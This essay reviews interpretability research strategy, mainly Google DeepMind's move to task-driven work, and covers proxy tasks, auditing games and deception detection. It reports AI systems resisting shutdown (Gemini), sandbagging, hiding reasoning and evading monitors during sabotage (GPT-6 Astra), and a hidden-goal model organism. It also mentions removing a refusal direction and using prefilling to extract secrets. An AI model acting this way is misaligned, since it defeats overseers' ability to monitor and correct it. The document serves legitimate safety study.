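The poor results with sparse autoencoders gave researchers a reason to spend less on one method. They did not settle whether to abandon full reverse engineering, since someone could equally have concluded that the field needed a better method. Google DeepMind's team made the larger argument in its December 2025 post. The pieces lie scattered among the main text, the footnotes and an appendix of objections, but in order they come to roughly this:

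1. The aim of the work is that AGI goes well.
2. The work should pay off within about ten years.
3. Near-complete reverse engineering of a network is still far off.
4. Interpretability can have an impact without near-complete understanding.
5. Current models now show the behaviours that safety researchers need to study.
6. So the marginal researcher, meaning the next person to enter the field or choose a new project, will probably do more good by working on safety-relevant tasks with today's models.

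Of these premises, the team mentions only the first two when it asks which of its beliefs are "load-bearing", and its approach depends on them less than that word suggests. The team would keep roughly the same approach if it had some other goal, because it thinks frequent checks against reality help with most long-term goals. A researcher who simply wanted to understand networks could do without a theory of change (an account of how a project would lead to the outcome she wants), but the team thinks she should still test her insights on objective tasks.

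The team is uncertain when AGI will come, so the ten-year premise is not a forecast. It thinks AGI is likely enough in the next two to five years to favour work that would be useful by then. But it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually divides into shorter steps. The team says either premise is enough to support some of the approach.

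The list doesn't include the difficulty of reverse engineering. The team now thinks the strongest argument for the new approach is just that it seems to have an impact, which is a claim about results more than a deduction from premises.

Someone could also share the team's urgency without accepting its conclusion. One commenter on the post concluded from short timelines that interpretability researchers should first consider moving to activism and policy, to gain more time. The team doesn't weigh this option, because it compares only kinds of research.

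### Obstacles to a complete account

One of the obstacles the team cites to support premise 3 is superposition that extends across layers. In a language model, each layer reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. Later layers read only the total, so they are unaffected by which layer contributed what. A feature may therefore depend on a few dozen neurons in layer 10 and a few dozen more in layer 11, all of which also serve other features. Researchers who analyze layer 10 alone will find a fragment that corresponds to nothing in particular. Some have built dictionaries that span several layers, called cross-layer transcoders, and used them to show that a model was planning ahead. The team counts that as a real discovery, but it has found that such relatives of the SAE have much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAEs.

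The team also says that the dictionaries' approximation error shows no signs of going away. Part of this error is real content, because a larger SAE picks up new concepts that a smaller one had left in the error. Some of the rest might be tolerable noise, since features that share neurons interfere slightly with one another, and even a perfect dictionary might leave a meaningless residue. Nobody knows how small the error would have to be to be tolerable, or how to work out from a given error what the SAE can do.

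Self-repair spoils the most natural experiment, which is to remove a component and see what changes. Suppose that component A adds 3 points to the model's score for the answer "Austin". Component B, in a later layer, adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2 points when A's contribution is missing. A researcher who removes A sees the score fall by only 1:

measured effect = direct contribution − compensation = 3 − 2 = 1

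If she removes B instead, nothing changes, and she may conclude that B plays no part in the answer. She has to remove both to see the whole drop of 3. With 100 components there are 4,950 pairs to try, and compensation can involve more than two components. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the team says that causal interventions don't give clean information.

The remaining obstacle is that most interpretability methods study a single forward pass, one run through the model's layers that produces one token (a word or piece of a word). Reasoning models now write thousands of tokens before they answer, and agents also call tools and read the results. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team describes a model solving a maths problem. The model writes 50 sentences of an approach that fails, then "Wait" and five sentences of checking. It tries another approach for 40 sentences,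 reaches the right answer, checks it for 15 more and repeats the answer.

A researcher wants to find the circuit behind that answer. The pass that produced the final answer probably copied it from earlier in the text. She could study the place where the answer first appears, but there the model may only have been combining its last two sentences of working. The hard part may have been choosing the second approach, spotting the mistake in the first, or writing "Wait" at all. A model with about 50 layers can do about 100 sequential steps of computation in one pass, and about 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. Between passes the model picks each token partly at random, and methods that trace influence backwards through the arithmetic can't trace it through that choice. If she edits a sentence and keeps the rest of the text, the model is continuing something it would not have written.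 If she lets it rewrite the rest, its reasoning will probably take a different course, and she will struggle to compare the two versions.

The team still calls this problem highly tractable. One approach it likes is to have the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often it gets the right answer. This shows which sentences affected the answer, but not what the network computed when it wrote them.

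Self-repair and sampling also make it harder for pragmatic researchers to find out why a model did something. But these researchers can settle for identifying the few sentences or components that mattered most, while a complete account has to cover all of them.

Premise 3 describes the field at the end of 2025 well, but it is weaker as a forecast. Larger SAEs turn some of the error into concepts, which could encourage an optimist to keep going. The team also considered networks designed to be interpretable from the start, and saw some progress but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models. All of this evidence is about existing methods, and the team doesn't claim that it shows more.

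### Legible structure and a long tail

Premise 4 rests on a view of networks' internals that the team gives in a footnote. In this view, networks have some legible structure, which contains the main qualitative causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics, which also matter for performance.

Refusal is a fair example of the legible part. Members of the team had earlier helped show that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. If this is right, removing that direction should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and it does. But knowing the direction isn't enough to predict exactly which borderline requests the model will refuse, or to explain why one odd phrasing gets through and another doesn't. Those details may depend on thousands of small, unrelated habits the model picked up in training.

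The team thinks interpretability has succeeded where it concentrated on the legible structure and has made little progress on the rest. The team wants to find out how much it can achieve by working with the legible part, and accepts strategies that ignore the heuristics or only limit their effect. It adds that the change of course doesn't depend on this view.

The weak version of premise 4, that partial understanding can be useful, doesn't depend on what is in the tail. One good case is enough to show it, and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was useful even though the researchers understood very little of what was going on in the model. The stronger version, that partial understanding will be enough for the problems that matter most, does depend on the tail. Redwood's sceptics had warned that the abilities worth worrying about could all lie in the part nobody had explained. Nanda guessed in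 his May 2025 post that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part. He said he could not be sure, and the December argument adds little support for the guess.

### Why a clean scan proves little

Nanda's May post argued against the claim that only interpretability can reliably detect deception in advanced AI, which he had once believed himself. The claim is attractive because a deceptive AI can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its own thoughts should be much harder. Nanda was responding to an essay in which Amodei hoped for an MRI of AI models, though he later corrected his framing because Amodei had not quite made that claim.

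Nanda replied that people were holding black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, to a standard that interpretability could not meet either. He suggested, loosely, that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He did not expect any current line of research, including interpretability, to reach that for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. Most of the best results concern toy models or outdated ones. A capable enough model might also learn to compute in ways the tools could not read.

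His most general point is about proving a negative. A researcher who finds a deception circuit has learned something important, but one who finds none may simply have missed it. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive. They have a tool that finds deception 70 per cent of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of deception falls only to

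(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3.2 per cent

To bring it down to 0.1 per cent, they would need a tool that finds deception about 99.1 per cent of the time. They would also need to confirm that rate, but nobody has a large collection of truly deceptive models to test the tool on.

One commenter on the May post proposed a way round this. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another agreed in principle, but pointed out that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny components studied. A third doubted that understanding the parts would be enough, because many heuristics that make sense individually might combine into something unforeseen.

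Nanda concluded that developers should use several imperfect safeguards together, and that interpretability is valuable if it fails on different cases from the others. Three safeguards that each miss 10 per cent of cases will together miss only 0.1 per cent if their failures are independent, which happens to match his figure for high reliability. If they all fail on the same cases, they will together still miss 10 per cent. A superintelligent system trying to evade them would look for cases that all three miss, so the 0.1 per cent figure is least trustworthy for such systems, where it matters most.

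By December the team had also narrowed the question, which helps more than adding safeguards. The companion post proposes "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Researchers start with one thing a model did, such as putting a security flaw into important code, and gather evidence for and against a specific explanation. They don't have to show that nothing bad exists anywhere in the network. The team admits that this problem is easier and leaves open what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving everyone.

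The reliability argument indirectly supports premise 4. Near-complete understanding mattered most for giving a guarantee, so if nobody can give one, there is less reason to insist on it. But this argument is only as strong as the forecast in premise 3. Nanda called his view that interpretability would never be truly reliable "a very strong statement" and said he was not that confident in it. In particular, he felt unable to predict what would happen if large numbers of AGIs started doing interpretability research.

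### What capable models changed

Critics have disputed premise 5 less than the others. Researchers had theorised about evaluation awareness for years, but before 2025 they had seen little more than models remarking that a question about one odd sentence in a long text looked like a test. In his December talk, Nanda said nobody could have studied the behaviour empirically a year earlier. When his team looked through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, it found some evaluation awareness and signs of something like frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading".

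Researchers can also give a model a particular behaviour, for instance by training it further on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then know the right answer when they test whether a method can find that behaviour.

The premise has a gap that the team acknowledges. Future models may reason in vectors that nobody can read, instead of in words. The team thinks detecting deception in such models is extremely important, but it can't tell what they will look like, so it finds the problem hard to study productively now. (Whether findings about today's models will carry over at all is a larger dispute.)

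Growing capability also makes premise 3 more plausible. Long chains of thought give researchers something interesting to explain, but the standard tools fail on them. As models improve, task-driven work therefore has better material to study, but a complete account becomes harder to reach unless methods improve at least as fast.

### Ngo's objection and Shah's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the style of reasoning in premises 1 and 2. Commenting on the Google DeepMind post, he wrote that thinking about theories of change, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important science, which often comes from curiosity and a wish to uncover deep truths. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and then pursuing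 only plans that would succeed within ten years. He also complained about a "marginalist" mindset in AI safety more broadly, and said that everyone seemed to have given up.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that some people think modest steps can reduce the risk a great deal, and that most progress happens that way. The team thanks him for having been right about many of its points well before it was, so he is not neutral. He named several lines of work, including AI control and chain-of-thought monitoring, that he thought could prevent a catastrophe. He added that developers might not be able to know in advance that they had solved the problem.

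Ngo then conceded that "marginalist" had combined two complaints. He distinguished work that mainly aims to persuade politicians and company leaders, engineering that tries to make models more aligned, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. In his view, ambitious interpretability had been an attempt at science, while pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering but might drift towards persuasion in practice. His example was work on stopping models from behaving differently in tests, which could help fix a model but could also end up mostly producing better evidence for decision-makers.

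The companion post partly supports his view. The team wants to establish whether a model was scheming or confused, partly so that it can give stakeholders rigorous evidence if it needs to justify serious action. It says that such evidence would also be valuable to people who want AI progress to pause. But the team sees producing this evidence as one of the purposes of its work, not a drift away from it.

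Ngo and Shah still disagreed about whether engineering helps at all. Ngo thought that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and rational agency are, were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good. He thought the rest might help, do harm or cancel out, and that if engineering succeeded, it would be by luck. Shah said that almost any action can backfire, and that any reasonable part of the field has at least a 10 per cent chance of doing harm. But he still expected engineering to reduce the risk from AI substantially on average.

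Shah was surprised that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent. Shah believes that in complex situations the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as conditions improve. On the standard logistic curve, the slope is p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of success. An improvement of 0.1 in conditions raises p by about 2.5 percentage points when p is 50 per cent, but by only about 0.1 of a point when p is 1 per cent. Someone who thinks success is neither hopeless nor assured should therefore expect ordinary improvements to raise its chance substantially. This seems a good reply to anyone who is fairly hopeful but dismisses engineering. It doesn't address the worry that nobody can tell which changes are improvements, which is closer to what Ngo doubted.

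Another commenter objected to Ngo's praise of curiosity, arguing that curiosity was also the main driver of AI progress until a few years ago. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had really been trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning researchers set this aside to pursue metrics that were easier to read. He admitted that it is easy to fit a story like this to the past.

Ngo and Shah can both be right about history, since most progress may be incremental while the largest discoveries come from people with no plan for using them. Ngo's objection therefore doesn't refute premise 2, but it does show the drawback of relying on that premise if safety turns out to need one of those large discoveries.

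### Breakthroughs nobody planned

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) made a gentler case using the history of glassmaking. In 1600 the craftsmen of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. Bau does not object to this practical work, and says he would be nearly blind without glasses. In 1609 Galileo ground his own lenses from Murano glass and improved the new Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification. The Venetian senators valued it for spotting distant ships and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical problem to solve, and saw craters on the Moon and the moons of Jupiter.

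A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and edited the essay to mention Galileo's interest in whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The corrected story is less awkward for the Google DeepMind team, which also favours curiosity in settings that already look important. The practical trade had supplied the lenses, and the discoveries came within months. The story is also a single famous success, so it is weak evidence about how often undirected research leads nowhere.

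Bau differs from the team more clearly over premise 1. He thinks the most important use of interpretability is to expand what people understand, for instance by teaching them things AIs have learned that no human has known. He also wants researchers to ask what thinking is, even without a practical reason to find out. Someone with those aims can accept premises 3, 4 and 5 and still stay with basic science.

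*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay published by Stanford, makes the stronger claim that deep causal theories "always" lead to transformative new techniques and products. It compares researchers who say they can do without such theories to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind. The word "always" is hard to defend, and the analogy doesn't show that interpretability researchers will find such a theory in time. The essay also recommends studying problems that matter instead of toy ones, which the team would endorse.

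The team accepted much of the objection in advance, saying that the most important insights might well come from undirected exploration. But it replied that the hard part is knowing which ideas are great, since a researcher who persists with a difficult direction may eventually succeed or may waste months. It therefore recommended regular checks, after which people could continue if they had new ideas or saw signs of progress.

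The size of this concession depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a curiosity-driven project has a one in 500 chance of a breakthrough worth 1,000 units, and a task-driven project has a one in two chance of a result worth 2. On average, the curiosity-driven project is worth 2 units and the task-driven one is worth 1. But if the breakthrough has only a 40 per cent chance of arriving in time to be useful, the curiosity-driven project's value falls to 0.8, below that of the task-driven one. Premise 2 therefore matters a great deal to the comparison, even though the team says it would want quick feedback on any timeline.

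Another worry is that researchers may learn less about models if projects continue only when they do well on tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying internals but then have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it. The projects that continue are those that perform better, whether or not anyone learned anything about the model. Its example is a method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words, though the description may include things the activations don't contain. The danger is real, but the team's definition of a task is broader than the critique allows. A task can be to make a prediction that would fail if the researcher had misunderstood the model, such as which small change to a prompt will stop it from deceiving.

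### The strategy the work serves

When Nanda invited objections for a possible follow-up, one reader asked what overall strategy pragmatic interpretability belongs to for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The reader could see how ambitious interpretability might transform the problem, by letting researchers find a network's goal and replace it with a better one, or guarantee that an AI was honestly reporting its beliefs. Pragmatic work seemed to the reader only to strengthen existing strategies.

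In the companion post, Google DeepMind's team largely accepts this description. They write that interpretability won't solve safety by itself, but that it can help other areas of safety by strengthening their weak points. It can make tests more trustworthy, show what a model actually learned from a safety technique, and provide low-compute monitors for models that might be working against their developers.

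Nanda was more pessimistic about superintelligence in the May post. He saw three options: not building it, relying on less powerful AI systems to find better safety methods first, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards and hoping for the best. He thought early transformative systems, which could change the world without being superintelligent, would probably be much easier to evaluate and control. Pragmatic interpretability fits a strategy of keeping those systems safe enough to be useful, then using them to work on making superintelligence safe. The strategy is coherent, but it leaves the hardest part to AI researchers that do not yet exist.

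The objection does not defeat premise 4, which is only that pragmatic work will have an impact, not that it will provide a solution. But it shows that the two programmes have different aims. Full reverse engineering, if it worked, might do things that no collection of monitors and case studies could. The team argues for leaving it because it is unlikely to work in time, so the comparison depends on premise 3.

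### A conclusion about the margin

Google DeepMind's team calls reverse engineering one bet among several and thinks some researchers should do curiosity-driven science. Its advice to do pragmatic work is for the marginal researcher, and the same premises would support different advice if most people were already doing that work.

The argument therefore also needs a premise about how researchers now divide their effort. The team expects curiosity-driven science to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing. That is plausible, but it concerns basic science in general. The team accepts that it is fair to question whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded, and finds it "pretty hard to tell". People often discussed full reverse engineering as the goal, but the team is less sure how many were working on it. This is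 probably the weakest step in the argument, and a decent survey of what interpretability researchers work on could strengthen or undermine it.

The advice also depends on the researcher. In his talk, Nanda said his team starts with everything that might help AGI go well and keeps what is on the critical path. It then narrows the list to what interpretability researchers are especially good at, and finally to what they can study on today's models. A researcher with a rare talent for theory might follow the same steps and choose a different project. The team also concedes that people often do better work on questions that excite them.

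Even for a typical researcher, the advice gets weaker as more people follow it. Each person who moves to pragmatic work leaves fewer easy problems for the next and makes reverse engineering a little more neglected. The team wrote in December 2025 that it looked forward to no longer considering its approach neglected.

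## Proxy tasks and the rule of trying simple methods first

A researcher who takes this advice still has to choose a project and tell whether it is making progress. In 2024, Google DeepMind's team spent months lowering the approximation error of its sparse autoencoders without knowing how low the error needed to be. The team now ties each project to a North Star and a proxy task, and tries simple methods before complicated ones.

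### From the goal to a task

A project's North Star is the intermediate goal it serves, which might be the ability to detect deception in future AI systems. Nobody can work on that directly, because those systems don't exist yet. A proxy task is an objective task researchers can do on today's models, with results that track progress towards the North Star. For deception, the proxy task might be catching the lies a current model tells when a user asks whether it faked its software tests.

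The team judges a proxy task by imagining that they have succeeded at it. If success would not convince them they had made progress toward the North Star, they need another task. Lowering an SAE's approximation error fails this test because the team sees no clear North Star that it serves.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a score that people try to raise. Researchers can use one as a proxy task, but they should change or drop it once a higher score no longer indicates progress. Many proxy tasks, such as working out a model's hidden goal, have no leaderboard.

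Marks had recommended something very similar in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. He defined a downstream application as a task whose goal doesn't mention interpretability. "Make this model more honest" is one, but "find the circuit for this behaviour" is not, because only interpretability could achieve it. Google DeepMind's team added the North Star because a researcher can solve a downstream task with an insight that is true but unimportant. Marks gave an extreme example in which someone discovers that GPT-2's internal representation of the words "tough luck" is 1.00001 times as large as it should be, with no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour.

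The team also distinguishes its work from applied interpretability, whose goal is a present-day use such as monitoring a product for misuse. Barez, Haklay and colleagues come closer to applied interpretability in a position paper. They argue that interpretability lacks good evaluation standards more than it lacks methods, and would judge it by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field.

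### Starting from the task

In a "focused project", as the team calls it, researchers choose the task early and let it guide everything else. The team's example is concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues developed in 2025 under its supervision. The team calls its account of the project stylised, so the actual work was probably less orderly.

The researchers wanted to improve fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose. Sometimes the training data contain a spurious cue, a pattern that accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. For example, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. If developers can't realistically remove the hints, they need another way to control what the model learns, and finding one became the North Star. For the proxy task, the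 researchers put a cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data.

Because every example has the cue, a model that relies on it can score just as well in training as one that has learned what its developers intended. If a few examples lacked the cue, ordinary training could use them to separate it from the real task.

Several ideas failed, including one that removed the unwanted concept from the training updates. The successful method removes it from the model's activations instead. If d is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the activations x become

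x′ = x − (x · d)d

The product x · d measures how far the activations extend along the concept's direction. Subtracting that multiple of d removes the component along d and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The model then has to fit the training examples without using that direction.

Marks, who worked on the method, reports the results in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. The researchers first tried the method on multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue. They then tried it on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. They wanted the model to learn to write insecure code without picking up the other bad behavior. The model still learned to write insecure code, and it was up to ten times less misaligned than models trained in the usual way.

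This is a fairly good proxy because it reproduces the difficulty that makes ordinary training fail. But someone still has to find the unwanted concept in the activations before removing it. That could be much harder if a future model detects training from many small cues that its developers haven't noticed.

### Starting from curiosity

In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity first and look for a task afterwards. The team recommends starting with settings that are likely to show interesting behaviour and where findings could matter for several reasons, such as reasoning models or real cases of deception. It holds projects on tiny models to a higher standard, because they may only uncover quirks. The researchers set a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and ask themselves every few days what the main idea is. When the time is up, they look for a task that would show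 whether they have learned anything real. If they can't find one, they can extend the limit once before moving on.

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin started this way with the question of what a reasoning model learns in training. Such a model begins as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then gets further training in working through problems. They compared the two models' predictions at each token of the reasoning model's text using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

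D = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability that the reasoning model gives to token t, q(t) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the models agree exactly, D is 0. If there are only two possible tokens, and the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 50 per cent chance where the base model gives it 1 per cent, D is about 1.6.

The large differences were rare and came mainly at the starts of certain sentences, such as those in which the model outputs "Wait" and goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait" and let the base model continue, it backtracked decently. They guessed that the base model already had the skill but was bad at timing it. The timing is difficult because a model gets stuck if it backtracks too little and keeps redoing the same work if it backtracks too often.

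To test the guess, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model only determines which kind of reasoning to use and when. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, including Nanda, describe a more developed version in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They trained a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 features, to sort the reasoning model's sentences into kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards it. As the hybrid writes, both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid uses that token. If they disagree, the SAE identifies the kind of reasoning from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model.

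The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

On one set of competition maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters got 61.1 per cent right, the reasoning model made from it 95.8 per cent, and the hybrid 81.8 per cent. The hybrid therefore recovered 20.7 of 34.7 points, or 60 per cent. The researchers tested nine pairs of models on three sets of questions:

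| Reasoning model | Extra training | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | More competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% | −9% |
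| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 16% |

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training rewards the good ones. In distillation, it learns to imitate reasoning written by another model. Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for distilled models. Averaging the table's rows suggests that the 11 per cent includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average about 8 per cent.

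The three 32-billion-parameter models make the fairest comparison because they share a base model. There too, the hybrid recovered far more for reinforcement learning than for distillation. So the original guess seems largely right for reinforcement learning, but the experiment doesn't support it for distillation. Distilled models may have learned new ways of reasoning from their teacher, or the researchers may have failed to find good steering vectors for them. Venhoff and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

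The hybrid recovered 76 per cent of the gap on average, but on competition maths the share fell to about half for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning. The share is higher for small models partly because their gap is small, only about 9 points for ORZ-0.5B on MATH500.

In the reinforcement-learning pairs, the reasoning model had little room to pass on a solution, even though it helps to decide where to steer and the vectors imitate its next tokens. The researchers steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens in these pairs, with a handful of vectors. In tests on two of the pairs, choosing the kind of reasoning at random cut the recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

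### Evidence in terms that outsiders can check

The team insists that researchers should not state this last step purely in interpretability's own terms. Suppose someone reports that an SAE feature is causally meaningful and, judging by the texts that activate it, seems to represent evaluation awareness. Both the feature and its interpretation come from the method being tested. It would be better evidence if steering with a vector made from test-related prompts changed how often a model resorts to blackmail, because people who doubt that features exist can still measure how often that happens.

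Marks's favourite cautionary example is the use of saliency maps to highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The maps convincingly picked out a bird's eye, beak and outline, but a 2018 study found that an untrained network with random parameters gave equally convincing maps. The method was apparently doing little more than finding edges. Experiments with random dictionaries have since raised the same doubt about probing scores for SAEs.

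An outside measure is not enough, because there are many ways to change behaviour without understanding anything. In another project the team supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying hallucination, in which a model invents facts. They came across SAE features that seemed to respond to whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar things or answer "I don't know" to simple questions.

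The team finds the result interesting, even though many steering vectors could disturb a model's "I don't know", because the search that found the features made no reference to refusing to answer. A vector fitted to produce refusals would have shown only that such a vector exists. How the researchers found the intervention therefore matters as much as its effect, and a benchmark score would reflect only the effect.

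### A hidden goal as a test of understanding

A task can also test understanding directly. Olah's team did this years ago by altering an image classifier and asking a colleague to find the change. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a similar auditing game at Anthropic with a language model that had a hidden goal.

The game concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught their model that reward models have certain biases, all of them fictional, toward things users don't want. The model picked up the corresponding habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and naming Python variables in a style that Python programmers avoid. The researchers also trained it never to admit knowing about the biases. Other researchers, who did not know the hidden goal, then had to find it.

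The auditors needed to find what connected the model's strange habits. A list of them would not have been a full answer, because the habits could have been unrelated. The people who set up the game knew the right answer, which makes the game a proxy task for the kind of explanation interpretability is meant to provide. In Marks's account, interpretability methods could show that the model was representing the idea of reward-model biases while it added the chocolate, and that this affected what it wrote.

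The result is weaker evidence that anyone needs those methods. Marks acknowledges that some behavioural techniques also worked well, and that he and his colleagues did not show that interpretability was the most effective way to win. The auditors also had a dataset that included the fine-tuning documents, which were a small and obviously suspicious fraction of it. Google DeepMind's team says that some solutions were therefore a "fancy semantic search" (searching text by meaning), and doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal. If a goal emerged from rewards during training, there might be no document describing it.

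A stricter version could withhold the training data from the auditors. The team accepts such artificial conditions when they make a task more like future situations. For example, it suggests barring researchers from reading a model's outputs and letting only a weaker model see them, to imitate studying an AI whose work no human can follow. But developers have their own training data, so withholding it would also make the game less realistic for them. There is probably no single best version, and a method that wins under several sets of conditions would be more convincing than one that wins only under the easiest.

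Researchers also know the correct answer in a proxy task, but may not when they study a real model. Marks warns that with a real model, a technique for extracting secrets can produce a false confession, in which the model describes a secret plan it doesn't have. Researchers may have no independent way to check a confession, whereas someone who tricks a model into giving a recipe can usually recognise a recipe.

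### Simple methods first

Under the team's rule of method minimalism, researchers start a chosen task with the quickest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a linear probe or adding a steering vector. They also try *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. They develop something more complicated only if these methods fail. When the team investigated why Gemini interfered with its own shutdown, reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt were enough, so they stopped there.

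Quick methods give more insight per hour. Complicated ones have more settings to adjust and more room for bugs, and developers may never use them on a large model if they are too awkward to run. Whether a method counts as simple depends on what is available, so a researcher who already has trained cross-layer transcoders should treat them as a standard tool. The team would also welcome a highly complex method, including one from ambitious interpretability, if it verifiably did better on an important task.

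The rule seems to conflict with advice to choose problems that suit interpretability. The team replies that a researcher can pick a problem because she expects to need a model's internals and still try every method, since she may be wrong. Marks's rule of thumb is that interpretability has more to offer when something prevents ordinary training from working. If researchers can easily observe a problem in a model's behaviour, they can usually train it away, and interpretability is unlikely to do better.

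Marks's medical example is a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays. All the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all those not showing it come from another, so the classifier learns to tell the hospitals apart. Collecting better data could mean moving sick patients. Even so, he thinks people with a practical problem should usually try to get better data before they try interpretability.

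Simple methods can also stop working. One commenter on the December post suspected that prefilling works because current models aren't looking out for it, and proposed testing it on a model organism that knows about it. The person who replied, apparently Nanda, agreed that model organisms could be used for narrow questions like this one, but doubted that discoveries made by exploring them freely would apply elsewhere.

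### Less readable reasoning

The chain of thought may be the most useful simple source of evidence, and its value depends on what models write down. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper in mid-2025 that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly deployed model, and reported a decline in monitorability, the degree to which monitoring can reveal a model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra could do badly on evaluations without being caught when testers instructed it to. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors while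 carrying out sabotage.

Part of the reason, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so it has less need to write down what it is doing. OpenAI also found that merely telling the model about a monitor on its chain of thought could make it write less. The company was still investigating why Astra had gained so much control over its reasoning, but was fairly confident that it had not significantly trained the model on how its reasoning looked.

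These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to hide something. They don't show that Astra hides things in ordinary use, and OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so harmful tasks that need long written reasoning may still be visible. But OpenAI expects to lose confidence in its monitoring if the trend continues in later models, and is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations.

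Method minimalism doesn't require researchers to trust the chain of thought, because under the rule they try something else if reading it fails. But they may not know it has failed. A researcher can see when a steering vector does nothing, because the behaviour doesn't change. A chain of thought that omits the real reason can still contain a plausible one, and she may stop there because the simple method seems to have worked.

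Researchers who follow the rule therefore need to test what they read. If the reasoning suggests that a model misunderstood an instruction, they can clarify the instruction and check whether the behaviour stops. Testing is harder for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), because a bad answer may look the same whether the model is hiding an ability or lacks it. Marks mentions early results suggesting that adding a little random noise to a model's activations might distinguish the two cases, since the noise could improve the performance of a model that is holding back.

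OpenAI's results also weaken the case for waiting until simple methods fail before developing others. Activation monitors take time to build and check. Researchers could test the other methods before anyone has to depend on them by seeing what they can find out about a current model without reading its chain of thought.

### A lie detector that passes its test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a hypothetical lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", in a model's reasoning. It could score perfectly on a benchmark while missing strategic deception entirely.

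Suppose that a share *a* of the lies in a test come with an admission. The detector catches all of those and none of the others, so the share of lies it catches is

(a × 1) + ((1 − a) × 0) = a

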